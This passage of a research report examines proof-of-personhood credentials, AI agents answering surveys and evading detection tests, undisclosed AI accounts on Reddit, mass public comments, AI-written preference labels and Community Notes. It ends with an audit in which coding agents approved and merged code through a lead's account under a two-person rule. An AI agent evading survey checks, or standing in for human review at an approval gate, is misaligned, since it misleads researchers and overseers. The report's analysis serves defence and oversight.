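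Vouching avoids both scanners and state records. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a scheme that uses the same two kinds of credential as Choudhuri and colleagues, with companies, universities or communities issuing the personhood credentials. According to Biometric Update, these "First Person" credentials rely on personal trust relationships instead of encrypted biometric identifiers. Marta's friends can confirm that she exists, but her colleagues in one city and her cousins in another might vouch for her under different names without either group knowing. Adler and colleagues suggest that the most fraud-resistant vouching systems may also need a biometric check, although many people choose vouching to avoid one.

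### World ID in use

The largest test of the biometric approach is World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. The system is built around the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). World, the wider project, was formerly called Worldcoin and offered people its own cryptocurrency for enrolling.

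World's count of its users rose from 6 million in July 2024 to about 17.9 million by April 2026. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes the 17.9 million as sign-ups and cites an estimate that 1.1 million of them are in North America. Porcelli describes about 18 million as verified people, also by World's own count. The difference between "sign-ups" and "verified people" matters because World ID has three levels of check: a selfie, a government ID, and an iris scan at an Orb, and each service decides which level it requires.

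A service that accepts a selfie gets much weaker evidence of uniqueness than one that requires the Orb, although both can say they use World ID. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could already produce realistic images of people who do not exist and help fake selfie-based identity checks. World opened its identity app for download in more than 150 countries in October, but its "Proof of Human" credential still requires an Orb visit, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

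World's partners include Zoom, which offers World ID to its business customers to guard against deepfakes; DocuSign, which has tested it for digital signatures; and Tinder, which has used it to show that a person is behind a profile. Torpey points out that Bain Capital and Pantera Capital are among World's launch partners for the Zoom product, and that Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have bought World's token. This financial interest makes their participation weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by an unconnected company would be.

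Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that at least ten countries had banned or investigated World by March 2026. The regulators' decisions mostly concern consent and data handling, not whether the Orb can tell people apart.

- **Germany.** In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority ordered World to set up a deletion procedure that complies with European law, according to Euronews (2024). World appealed.
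- **Philippines.** In October 2025 the privacy regulator ordered a halt. It held that consent is no longer a genuine choice when "the lure of compensation" compromises it, as Biometric Update reports.
- **Thailand.** In November 2025 the regulator ruled against collecting iris scans in exchange for cryptocurrency and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). The company paused its scans and planned to go to court, as reported in Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*.
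- **Colombia.** The regulator ordered a permanent closure in October 2025, when nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. It rejected the companies' appeal in June 2026, which made the closure final, as Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* reports.

World's privacy chief told Biometric Update that the German decision concerned old processes that stored scanned irises in a database. World says it now splits each encrypted iris code into three pieces and deletes the code from its own systems, which should make a leak less damaging. However, BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* reports that the Philippine regulator found no technical evidence for the company's claim that the Orb deletes biometric data within seconds.

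The Philippine regulator also argued that a person's physical presence at registration could already show that they were not a bot. Presence does show that the person exists, but not whether they registered last week at another location. A service that needs only proof of existence could do without the iris scan, while one that needs proof of uniqueness requires something beyond physical presence to recognise people who come back.

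The right to deletion creates a similar problem. If World erases everything derived from Marta's irises at her request, it can no longer recognise her, and she can enrol again. World could cancel her old credential so that she never has two at once, but the new one would give her a new code at every service, including any that had banned her. Adler and colleagues note more generally that the easier it is to cancel a credential and get another, the harder it is to enforce a limit of one per person.

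### Exclusion, pressure and power

Adler and colleagues devote a chapter to the ways their proposal could do harm. Refugees and people whose citizenship changes may struggle to get or keep a credential based on documents. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might dismiss what unverified people write. People might also speak less freely because they fear someone can trace them, even if the cryptography prevents it.

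Pressure can also come from an employer. World offers to place Orbs inside client offices, according to Torpey, and Axios reports that the investment firm VanEck has tested one for verifying employees. Employees may find it hard to refuse an eye scan their boss has arranged, even when there is a consent form. In Colombia, by contrast, people who want to enrol can't, so a service that accepts only Orb credentials would exclude new users there.

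Critics also have reason to ask who benefits. Altman runs OpenAI, whose agents make it harder to tell who is human online, and he co-founded Tools for Humanity, which sells a way to verify it. Adler and Hitzig were affiliated with OpenAI when they published their proposal, and they thanked a Tools for Humanity employee for detailed explanations. They state in the paper that they do not endorse World ID or any other system, and they prefer several competing issuers to one dominant company.

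Defenders argue that the alternative may be worse, because platforms that can't easily confirm that users are people may ask everyone for a passport. Something like this has already happened with age checks in some US states. Porcelli cites research showing that a single provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify ages there, often requiring face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit. A working personhood credential would reveal far less. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues for starting now because existing standards for digital credentials suit a system with many issuers.

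The defence is strongest where a service would otherwise demand a name and a document. It is much weaker for a service that has so far asked for nothing, such as a forum where people discuss an illness, because some people will leave rather than enrol for even a private credential. Adler and colleagues suggest reducing exclusion by making credentials optional and using them for extra features, with basic access open to all. A forum could, for example, let everyone post but require a credential to vote in its polls.

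### What the proof leaves unanswered

Proof of personhood gives a service good evidence that a person exists, because the issuer met a person or checked a document that a person had to obtain. That evidence dates from enrolment. If the holder later dies or gives the credential away, it may keep working until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

Each issuer can ensure uniqueness only among its own credentials, and only as reliably as its check allows. The design deliberately withholds the holder's identity, which suits a petition but not a video call about a large payment, where a finance team needs to know that the caller is the finance director. DocuSign faces the same issue with contracts. Proof that a person signed is useful, but the other party also needs to know who signed.

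A personhood proof does not by itself show that the person is present. In Porcelli's design, Marta's browser stores her tokens and spends one whenever a participating site requests it. If her agent is using the browser, it spends the same tokens, so the site can't distinguish the agent from her. Porcelli intends this. One of the design's goals is "delegation tolerance", which means that a program may use the site within the allowance of a person who vouches for it. The design aims to keep out machines that nobody vouches for.

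Many services would also ask for the proof only at registration. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that wants to stop verified users from delegating conversations to an agent. The credential shows that a person signed up, but to detect delegation the app would have to judge behaviour, such as whether an account is active at all hours, with the errors described in the previous section.

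The proof also doesn't show that the person made a particular decision. Even if Marta is holding her phone when it sends the proof, this shows only that a valid holder is involved, not that she has read the petition. The service needs separate evidence to connect her to a particular choice. Devices can supply some of this evidence by requiring a fingerprint before they sign a specific approval, which a later section examines.

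### Credentials that people lend, sell or give up under pressure

Everything so far assumes that the enrolled person still controls the credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credential and automated agents cannot generate it. Idena, an earlier system, checked people through tests they took at the same time. Porcelli notes that outsiders then rented the keys of verified people and acted as their puppeteers.

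A one-per-person limit makes this trade more expensive. A buyer who wants 100,000 votes in a poll needs 100,000 enrolled people willing to sell. At a hypothetical $5 each, that would cost $500,000, and that many sellers would be hard to keep quiet. Adler and colleagues expect the price to be higher than for ordinary fake accounts because supply is limited and each seller loses their only credential from that issuer. As with CAPTCHAs, the extra cost does little to protect a single approval, because the buyer needs only one willing seller.

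The privacy protections make a sold credential more valuable. A buyer can use it to open an account on every site that accepts it, and because each site sees a different code, sites can't tell from the codes that the accounts share an owner. If one site bans the buyer's account, the accounts on other sites still work. Linking the codes would reveal which accounts belong to the buyer, but it would do the same to every honest holder.

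Lending is even harder to define as abuse. A daughter may use her father's credential to help him renew a library book, and a person may let an assistant use theirs for errands. Porcelli admits that the system can't distinguish a rented token from a delegated one. Holders may also be coerced. A controlling partner or an employer could keep someone's phone, or make them enrol in the first place, and the cryptographic proof would be just as valid.

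The proposed remedies each help with part of this, and each has a cost.

**A fresh face check** compares the person in front of the camera with a picture taken at enrolment. It should stop someone who has bought another person's credential. World's tools for banks already check whether a live person is in front of the camera, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). The check also gives some evidence that the holder is present, but only at that moment, and the holder can then hand control back to an agent. A coerced holder will pass it too. Somebody has to store the enrolment picture, either on the person's own device or in a database. Frequent checks would be a burden for people who can't easily use a camera. The check also becomes weaker as fakes improve, and by 2024 Adler and colleagues no longer regarded a requested pose on a live video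 call as reliable evidence.

**Limits** reduce how much a buyer gets. A credential that expires every month is worth less than one that lasts for years, and a fixed number of tokens limits how much anyone can do with them. In Porcelli's design, a person who rents out tokens has fewer left for their own use. But the limits also affect honest users. Someone who visits many sites may run out of tokens, and someone who lives far from an enrolment centre may lose access if renewal requires a visit. More frequent renewal also gives the issuer more information about when people are active.

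**Revocation** lets an issuer cancel a credential after a theft or sale, but the issuer has to know which credential to cancel. An issuer that keeps no link between Marta and her credential protects her privacy but can't easily help when she loses her phone. It could give her a backup code at enrolment, which she may also lose, or keep encrypted information about her, which someone might later misuse. Revocation also gives the issuer power over the holder. In Porcelli's design, a state that revokes a person's identity data stops them from getting new tokens, although the old ones work until the current period ends.

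The right remedy depends on the signal. A forum poll can probably tolerate some lending, so short expiry and a limit on accounts may be enough. A face check for every vote would be too burdensome for such a small improvement. A bank has better reasons to check a face before a large transfer, but it already knows who its customer is, so anonymous proof of personhood adds little.

### AgentKit and agents that carry proof of a person

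World launched AgentKit in March 2026 so that verified people could let agents use their proof of personhood. Websites often block agents because they can't tell a customer's assistant from part of a botnet. With AgentKit, an agent can show that a real, distinct person is behind it without revealing who that person is. World calls this a "human-backed agent", as quoted in The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

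Exa, which provides web search for software, uses AgentKit to share out free searches. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the process:

1. A verified person registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a register that links wallets to people. According to Browserbase, registration requires an Orb scan and happens only once.
2. When the agent asks for a search, Exa sends it a challenge, and the agent signs this with the wallet's key.
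3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the person.
4. If that person has free searches left this month, Exa provides the results. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month, shared among all their agents. If Marta registers fifty agents, they share 100 free searches rather than 5,000. A website could also use the same identifier to limit how many agents it admits per person, for example to three.

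Such a cap would have been useful on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Snow recounts that 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody knew how many people were behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the combination AgentKit provides: at most one root credential per person, and a visible link between each agent and its principal, the person it acts for. Other agents could then tell whether ten apparently independent recommendations all came from one person's agents.

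In DefiLlama's interview *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer explains that charging agents a fee would not be enough, because agents that can pay could buy all the tickets for a concert. A limit per person would share them out more fairly. This argument works well for ticketing, where it hardly matters whether Marta or her agent buys the ticket as long as she gets no more than her share.

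AgentKit may give up some of the privacy in the original proposal. Exa looks up a wallet in AgentBook, a shared register, and receives an identifier for the person. Another service that looked up the same wallet would presumably receive the same identifier, and the two could combine their records of what Marta's agents did. Adler and colleagues' service-specific codes were meant to prevent this. Using a different wallet for each service would not help if AgentBook gives all of a person's wallets the same identifier, as it must for Exa's limit to work.

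The link between a "human-backed" agent and a person is also weaker than the term implies. Unchained reports that World has since opened AgentKit to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Once the agent is connected, its owner can leave it running for weeks. If the agent that attacked matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh had carried such a proof, he would have known that a verified person had registered it. GitHub could perhaps have blocked that person's other agents. But Shambaugh still would not have known who the person was or whether they had wanted the attack.

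If a poll accepts one vote per AgentKit identifier and receives 1,000 votes, the identifiers belong to 1,000 different people, provided the enrolment checks worked and nobody sold a credential. But agents could have cast all of those votes for owners who had never heard of the poll.

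## Are ratings, surveys and public comments still human?

A single online poll vote, survey answer, star rating or letter to a public agency rarely decides anything. These signals guide decisions only in aggregate, so few organisations check each one closely. The total can mislead them if one actor supplies many of the answers, or if many real participants each have a model answer for them. Limiting each person to one credential would reduce the first problem but not the second, because those participants are already distinct people. The second problem currently looks larger in paid online research, where the evidence is best.

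### How a few false answers change a total

Suppose a share c of the responses to a poll are false. The poll then reports:

reported support = (1 − c) × support among people + c × support among false responses

If 520 of 1,000 people favour a proposal, adding 41 false responses against it cuts support from 52% to just under 50%, even though the false responses make up less than 4% of the total. Sampling error is about three percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,000, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The error from false responses doesn't shrink if their share stays the same, so a poll of 100,000 with 4% false responses could be just as wrong while looking far more precise. The size of this error depends on how much the false responses differ from the real ones, so agents whose answers matched the public's wouldn't change the result.

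### Agents that take surveys

An agent can produce survey answers that a researcher would accept. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested one that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model and played a new invented person in each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Its answers were also consistent. Average rent rose with income, and personas over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events. The agent knew 74.8% of US state capitals, a suspiciously high share, although personas without a high-school education got only 30% right. It could also push a poll's result in a chosen direction when instructed to.

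Those tests measured what an agent can do, not how many agents are taking real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who gets help from a model, a person who gives an agent a survey link, and an agent that joins a managed panel and keeps working there unaided. They think Westwood demonstrated only the second case. Panel companies such as Prolific keep lasting records of each member's identity, device and behaviour, so an agent would need a believable history as well as believable answers. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

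In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among online survey respondents. They first tried twelve detection tests on 211 people, tested in person, and on commercial agents. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the agents failed. Some of the rejected tests caught hardly any agents. Others flagged more than 16% of the people, so a researcher who used them without a human comparison would have counted many people as agents. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

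| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The gap between Prolific and the in-person group could be chance. A failed test also doesn't prove that an agent answered, since people at home can look things up or paste text in ways they wouldn't in front of a researcher. Some agents may have gone undetected, but the five tests caught every agent that ran on its own except one, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so nobody would run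 it for the fee. Someone who wanted to change a poll might still pay about $255 for 41 responses, though they would also have to get 41 accounts onto the panel.

A Prolific-funded study found fewer suspect responses. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led it, thinks even the flagged responses came mostly from older scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, because they were careless and inconsistent, while the chatbots his team tried did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's detector. The Association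 for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman traced some apparent bots to people abroad with little English who answer surveys for money.

The studies disagree about how common agents are, but both found far more of them on MTurk than elsewhere, so a researcher's choice of platform can change a finding. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person one. Agents and their users probably differ from other people on this question more than on most, so removing flagged responses may change other results less. If some of the flagged respondents were real people who paste from chatbots,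 their approval was sincere, and deleting their responses makes the public look more disapproving than it is.

### People who hand their answers to a model

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, took up language models quickly. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had MTurk workers summarise abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a model. Summaries are easy to delegate to a model, and the researchers warned that other tasks might differ.

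A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated LLM use at about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But workers who were asked not to use them wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information, so researchers who want human text may have to accept somewhat lower quality.

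Later figures are no lower. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a more recent Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have been pasting their own words. Both figures are far above the 6% of Prolific respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, but those tests look for an agent that takes the whole survey. The group acknowledges that the tests may miss a person who gets help with an answer. A panel can therefore have almost no agents even if a third of its members use AI for open-ended questions.

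Researchers have noticed what appear to be AI-written answers from crowd workers, but they have no settled way of handling them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they thought a model had written. The usual clues were an AI-like style and very fast completion, and only five of the 44 had used detection software. Twenty-five excluded suspect answers, while six kept them in the data and treated them like any others. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

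The follow-up study found that model-assisted answers were good but homogeneous, which matters more for a survey than for a summary. If a thousand people consult the same model, their answers share its leanings and no longer count as a thousand independent opinions. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers a sample is worth with this formula:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

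Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. With 1,000 answers and a correlation of 0.01, the effective size is about 91, even though every respondent is real and has answered once.

### AI accounts in a Reddit debate

Participants in an online discussion often judge what others think just by reading the comments. The University of Zurich study mentioned earlier, with its undisclosed AI accounts, took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the project ran between November 2024 and March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that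 people reviewed the comments before posting them.

The accounts used fake identities and personal stories. The researchers measured success by "deltas", which the person who posted the opinion can award to comments that changed their mind. The Decoder reports that comments the model had tailored to the user had the highest success rate, 18%, and that users didn't notice they were talking to AI.

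Real people awarded the deltas, presumably because they had changed their minds, so checking who awarded them would have revealed no problem. But those users believed that several people with relevant experience were disagreeing with them, when one research team controlled all the accounts. The invented stories also make the 18% hard to interpret, since a user may have deferred to a supposed witness rather than been persuaded by the argument.

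Neither Reddit nor the forum's moderators knew about the project beforehand, and Reddit banned the accounts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the research. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish. The moderators said that people "do not come here to discuss their views with AI", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

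### 20,000 comments to an air-quality agency

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The rules had drawn more than 20,000 opposing comments, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the opposing comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy campaigns.

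Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that district staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about the letters in their names. This is direct evidence of missing consent for three comments, but it gives no reliable rate for the rest. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of comments without consent could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and people who chose to reply may not be typical. The district called the result inconclusive, although its staff had found other oddities, including an email that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district had drafted.

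AI's role in the campaign is also uncertain. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI to write these comments, though he confirms that the company offers it and says it contacted more than half a million people to gather support. Planning Magazine describes the case as AI agents diluting communities' voices, which goes further than the evidence. Consent matters more here than authorship. A comment expresses a resident's view if they read a model's draft, agreed with it and sent it, but not if someone used their name without permission, even on a letter written by a person.

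The board also faced pressure beyond the comments. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. Still, agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not sent them. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails about Bay Area air rules went out in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had backed the southern California rules.

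### Preference labels that a model writes

AI companies collect judgements in bulk to shape how their models behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People rank several of a model's answers to the same request.
2. If more than one person judged an answer, the company combines their rankings.
3. The company uses the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, which can score any answer.
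4. It then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Each label affects how the reward model scores answers that nobody has looked at. Suppose labellers paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. If the chatbot favours long, cautious answers, the reward model learns to score them highly and the new model learns to write them. The company has then copied the chatbot's preferences while believing it has learned what people like.

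Some labellers use AI to rate AI output. A spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies, said it had caught some contractors doing this, according to Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. Futurism cites internal documents from Scale AI, another supplier, that describe "GPT-generated thought processes" in work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Neither report gives the share of labels produced with AI.

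A company's usual tests might not reveal that AI wrote some of its preference labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of preference labels and found that the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, while the standard accuracy score barely changed. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a quarter of the labels are swapped. Recorded support for A is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. A's lead has fallen from 60 points to 30, but a test that checks only which answer wins gives the same result. Wu also found that when half the labels were corrupt, picking answers by their reward was no better than picking at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising. A chatbot's labels would err more consistently than random swaps do, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to the effect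 of AI-written labels.

Human labels also have faults. In another of Wu's experiments, the researcher secretly swapped people's choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

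AI help can improve labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several methods against a trusted set of human labels. On objective questions, people working alone agreed with that set 81% of the time, and people guiding a model agreed 87% of the time. On subjective questions, basic AI help made little difference (76% alone, 77% with the model), but giving the model similar past examples raised agreement to 84%. A model working alone reached only 63%. Help with checking a sum or a fact therefore seems harmless, as long as the company knows about it. For questions of taste or values, the company needs the labeller's own reaction, which undisclosed AI use removes.

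### AI writers and human raters on X

X's Community Notes deliberately combines AI output with human judgement. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows the notes that people with differing views find helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, while only people rate them. They argue that the public trusts a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who drafted it.

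The system predicts how rater u will rate note n as follows:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first two terms measure how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The last term measures how the rater's viewpoint affects their rating of this type of note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. If one political camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term explains most of the ratings and the note's own score stays low.

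X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review later counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 one program, X's own Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes shown. Among posts with a note that raters had approved, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. X's interface for AI writers lets them fetch posts and submit, test, track and delete notes, but has no function for rating.

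That omission keeps registered AI writers from rating notes, but it doesn't stop a volunteer from letting an agent rate them through an ordinary login. The design depends on raters being separate people who judge each note for themselves. This matters because a few early raters can decide which notes everyone else gets to judge: a note needs only about ten ratings to appear, and the Community Writer may withdraw one after as few as three.

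X also used ratings to train an AI note writer, customising one of its Grok models on data about which notes people had found helpful. If many raters asked Grok whether a note was right, its own answers would be fed back into its training as human feedback. Li and colleagues warn that even when every rater is human, a model trained to win high ratings may become persuasive without being accurate. They suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note to help the rater. That could expose errors, but the rater would then depend on how the systems framed the dispute.

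### Remedies for surveys, comments and votes

For surveys, a well-managed panel is probably the best first step. Its members have a history with the company, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that careful enrolment keeps most agents out. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms still require little proof that a participant is human. Researchers can add their own tests, but should vary them, because the designer of the agent that escaped detection knew which tests to expect. They can also ask participants not to use AI, which takes little effort and helped in the crowd-work experiment.

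In-person surveys give the strongest evidence that a person answered unaided. They cost more and usually reach a less varied group. Gordon calls a general return to them "extremely regressive", though his employer sells the online alternative. Researchers could instead use a small in-person sample to check a larger online one, as Zhang and colleagues did.

If the forum had required one credential per person, the Zurich team would have found it much harder to run dozens of accounts. This requirement would help less with surveys, where the larger problem seems to be real participants who copy answers from a chatbot.

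People also have fair reasons to use AI. Someone who has dyslexia or is writing in a second language may express an opinion better with a model's help. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes a useful distinction between help with the surface of an answer and help that shapes the response itself. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because even light editing by a model can alter a text's meaning, according to research that Velutharambath and colleagues cite. Surveys can reduce the problem by asking for a simple choice before any written explanation, but studies of how people write have to exclude AI help altogether.

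Public agencies can be less strict about how comments are drafted if they are stricter about checking that the people named on them consented. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. If the portal sent each named person the final text and required their confirmation, the agency would find out about missing consent before a vote, without having to contact 172 people afterwards. Confirmed comments would still overrepresent whoever ran the best campaign, as comments did before AI. An agency that wants to know how many residents object can survey a random sample, and read the comments for their arguments.

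## What does an approval prove once an agent can submit it?

One false rating rarely changes an average, but one approval can release a payment or put new code into a product. Many organisations therefore use an approval gate, which blocks an action until someone records an approval. If an agent can submit the approval through a person's account, the record proves that the account approved a particular item at a particular time, but it no longer proves that a person decided anything. The most detailed evidence comes from Bashi AI, the London startup where coding agents approved changes through the technical lead's account. The lead later counted the approvals.

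### What the Bashi AI audit found

Bashi AI's software reads confidential financial documents, and prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects them. The company was preparing for SOC 2, a widely used audit of how businesses handle customer data. Under SOC 2, a company should control changes to its software by authorising, testing and approving them. Bashi AI chose to demonstrate this control with a two-person rule, which SOC 2 does not require. A change could enter the main version of the code only after the required automated tests had passed and someone other than its author had approved it.

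Such rules apply the principle of separation of duties, which says that no single person can complete a sensitive task alone. An employee trying to slip something harmful into the product would need a colleague to miss it or join in. A second reader could also catch an honest mistake.

Manji was the technical lead of a three-person engineering team in which everyone used agents. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through the lead's own account. One session reviewed the other two engineers' changes and submitted approvals, while another merged approved changes into the code.

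Manji studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He or she used GitHub's records to identify which account had acted, and about 2,240 saved session files from the lead's computer to identify which commands agents had issued. Manji matched each approval or merge command to the event that followed it on GitHub, then checked 30 matches by hand. All 15 approval matches were correct, as were 14 of the 15 merge matches. The sample is small, so even if one match in ten were wrong, all 15 approval matches would be correct about a fifth of the time. But an error rate that high would not change the overall pattern.

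Agents appear to have been involved in 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%). From 28 September, when the team began working under the two-person rule, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted all of those approvals.

From 3 October, every change to the main code met the rule. The team merged 263 changes there, excluding routine bot updates. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of agent work, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, while GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work. Before 3 October, and in parts of the code the rule did not cover, the team merged some changes without the evidence the rule required.

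### Who made the decision

Manji made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to an agent, but did not note which. The transcripts show the agent's commands but not whether Manji had read the changes, so nobody can establish whether Manji or an agent decided on any of the 71 merges.

Manji sets out what evidence exists for each step of a change that the lead's account approved and merged. In outline:

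| Step | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent marks on the change; the command that opened the pull request | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | The agent's review in the transcript; the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether the lead or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account; the transcript for the agent session | Nothing |
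| Merging | GitHub for the account; the transcript for the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

Separation of duties depends on the step with no evidence. The rest of the table required transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, so Manji could look back only to mid-September. Most teams could probably reconstruct less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

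The agent-submitted approvals may still have provided some separation. The agent that approved an engineer's change took its instructions from the lead, so an engineer acting alone had to get past a check that someone else controlled. That check was probably weaker than review by a second person, because agents built on the same model can overlook the same problems. An auditor would also have assumed that the lead had looked at the change.

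The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but that does not make them human-only either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. Manji asked the two engineers how strongly they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line, and they answered 3 and 4 out of 5. So even when a person certainly gave an approval, they may have accepted the change after checking only what the agent found, while someone reading the record may assume they read the change itself.

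An approval record can also omit a reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes instead of approving.

### How far the audit can be trusted, and what it recommends

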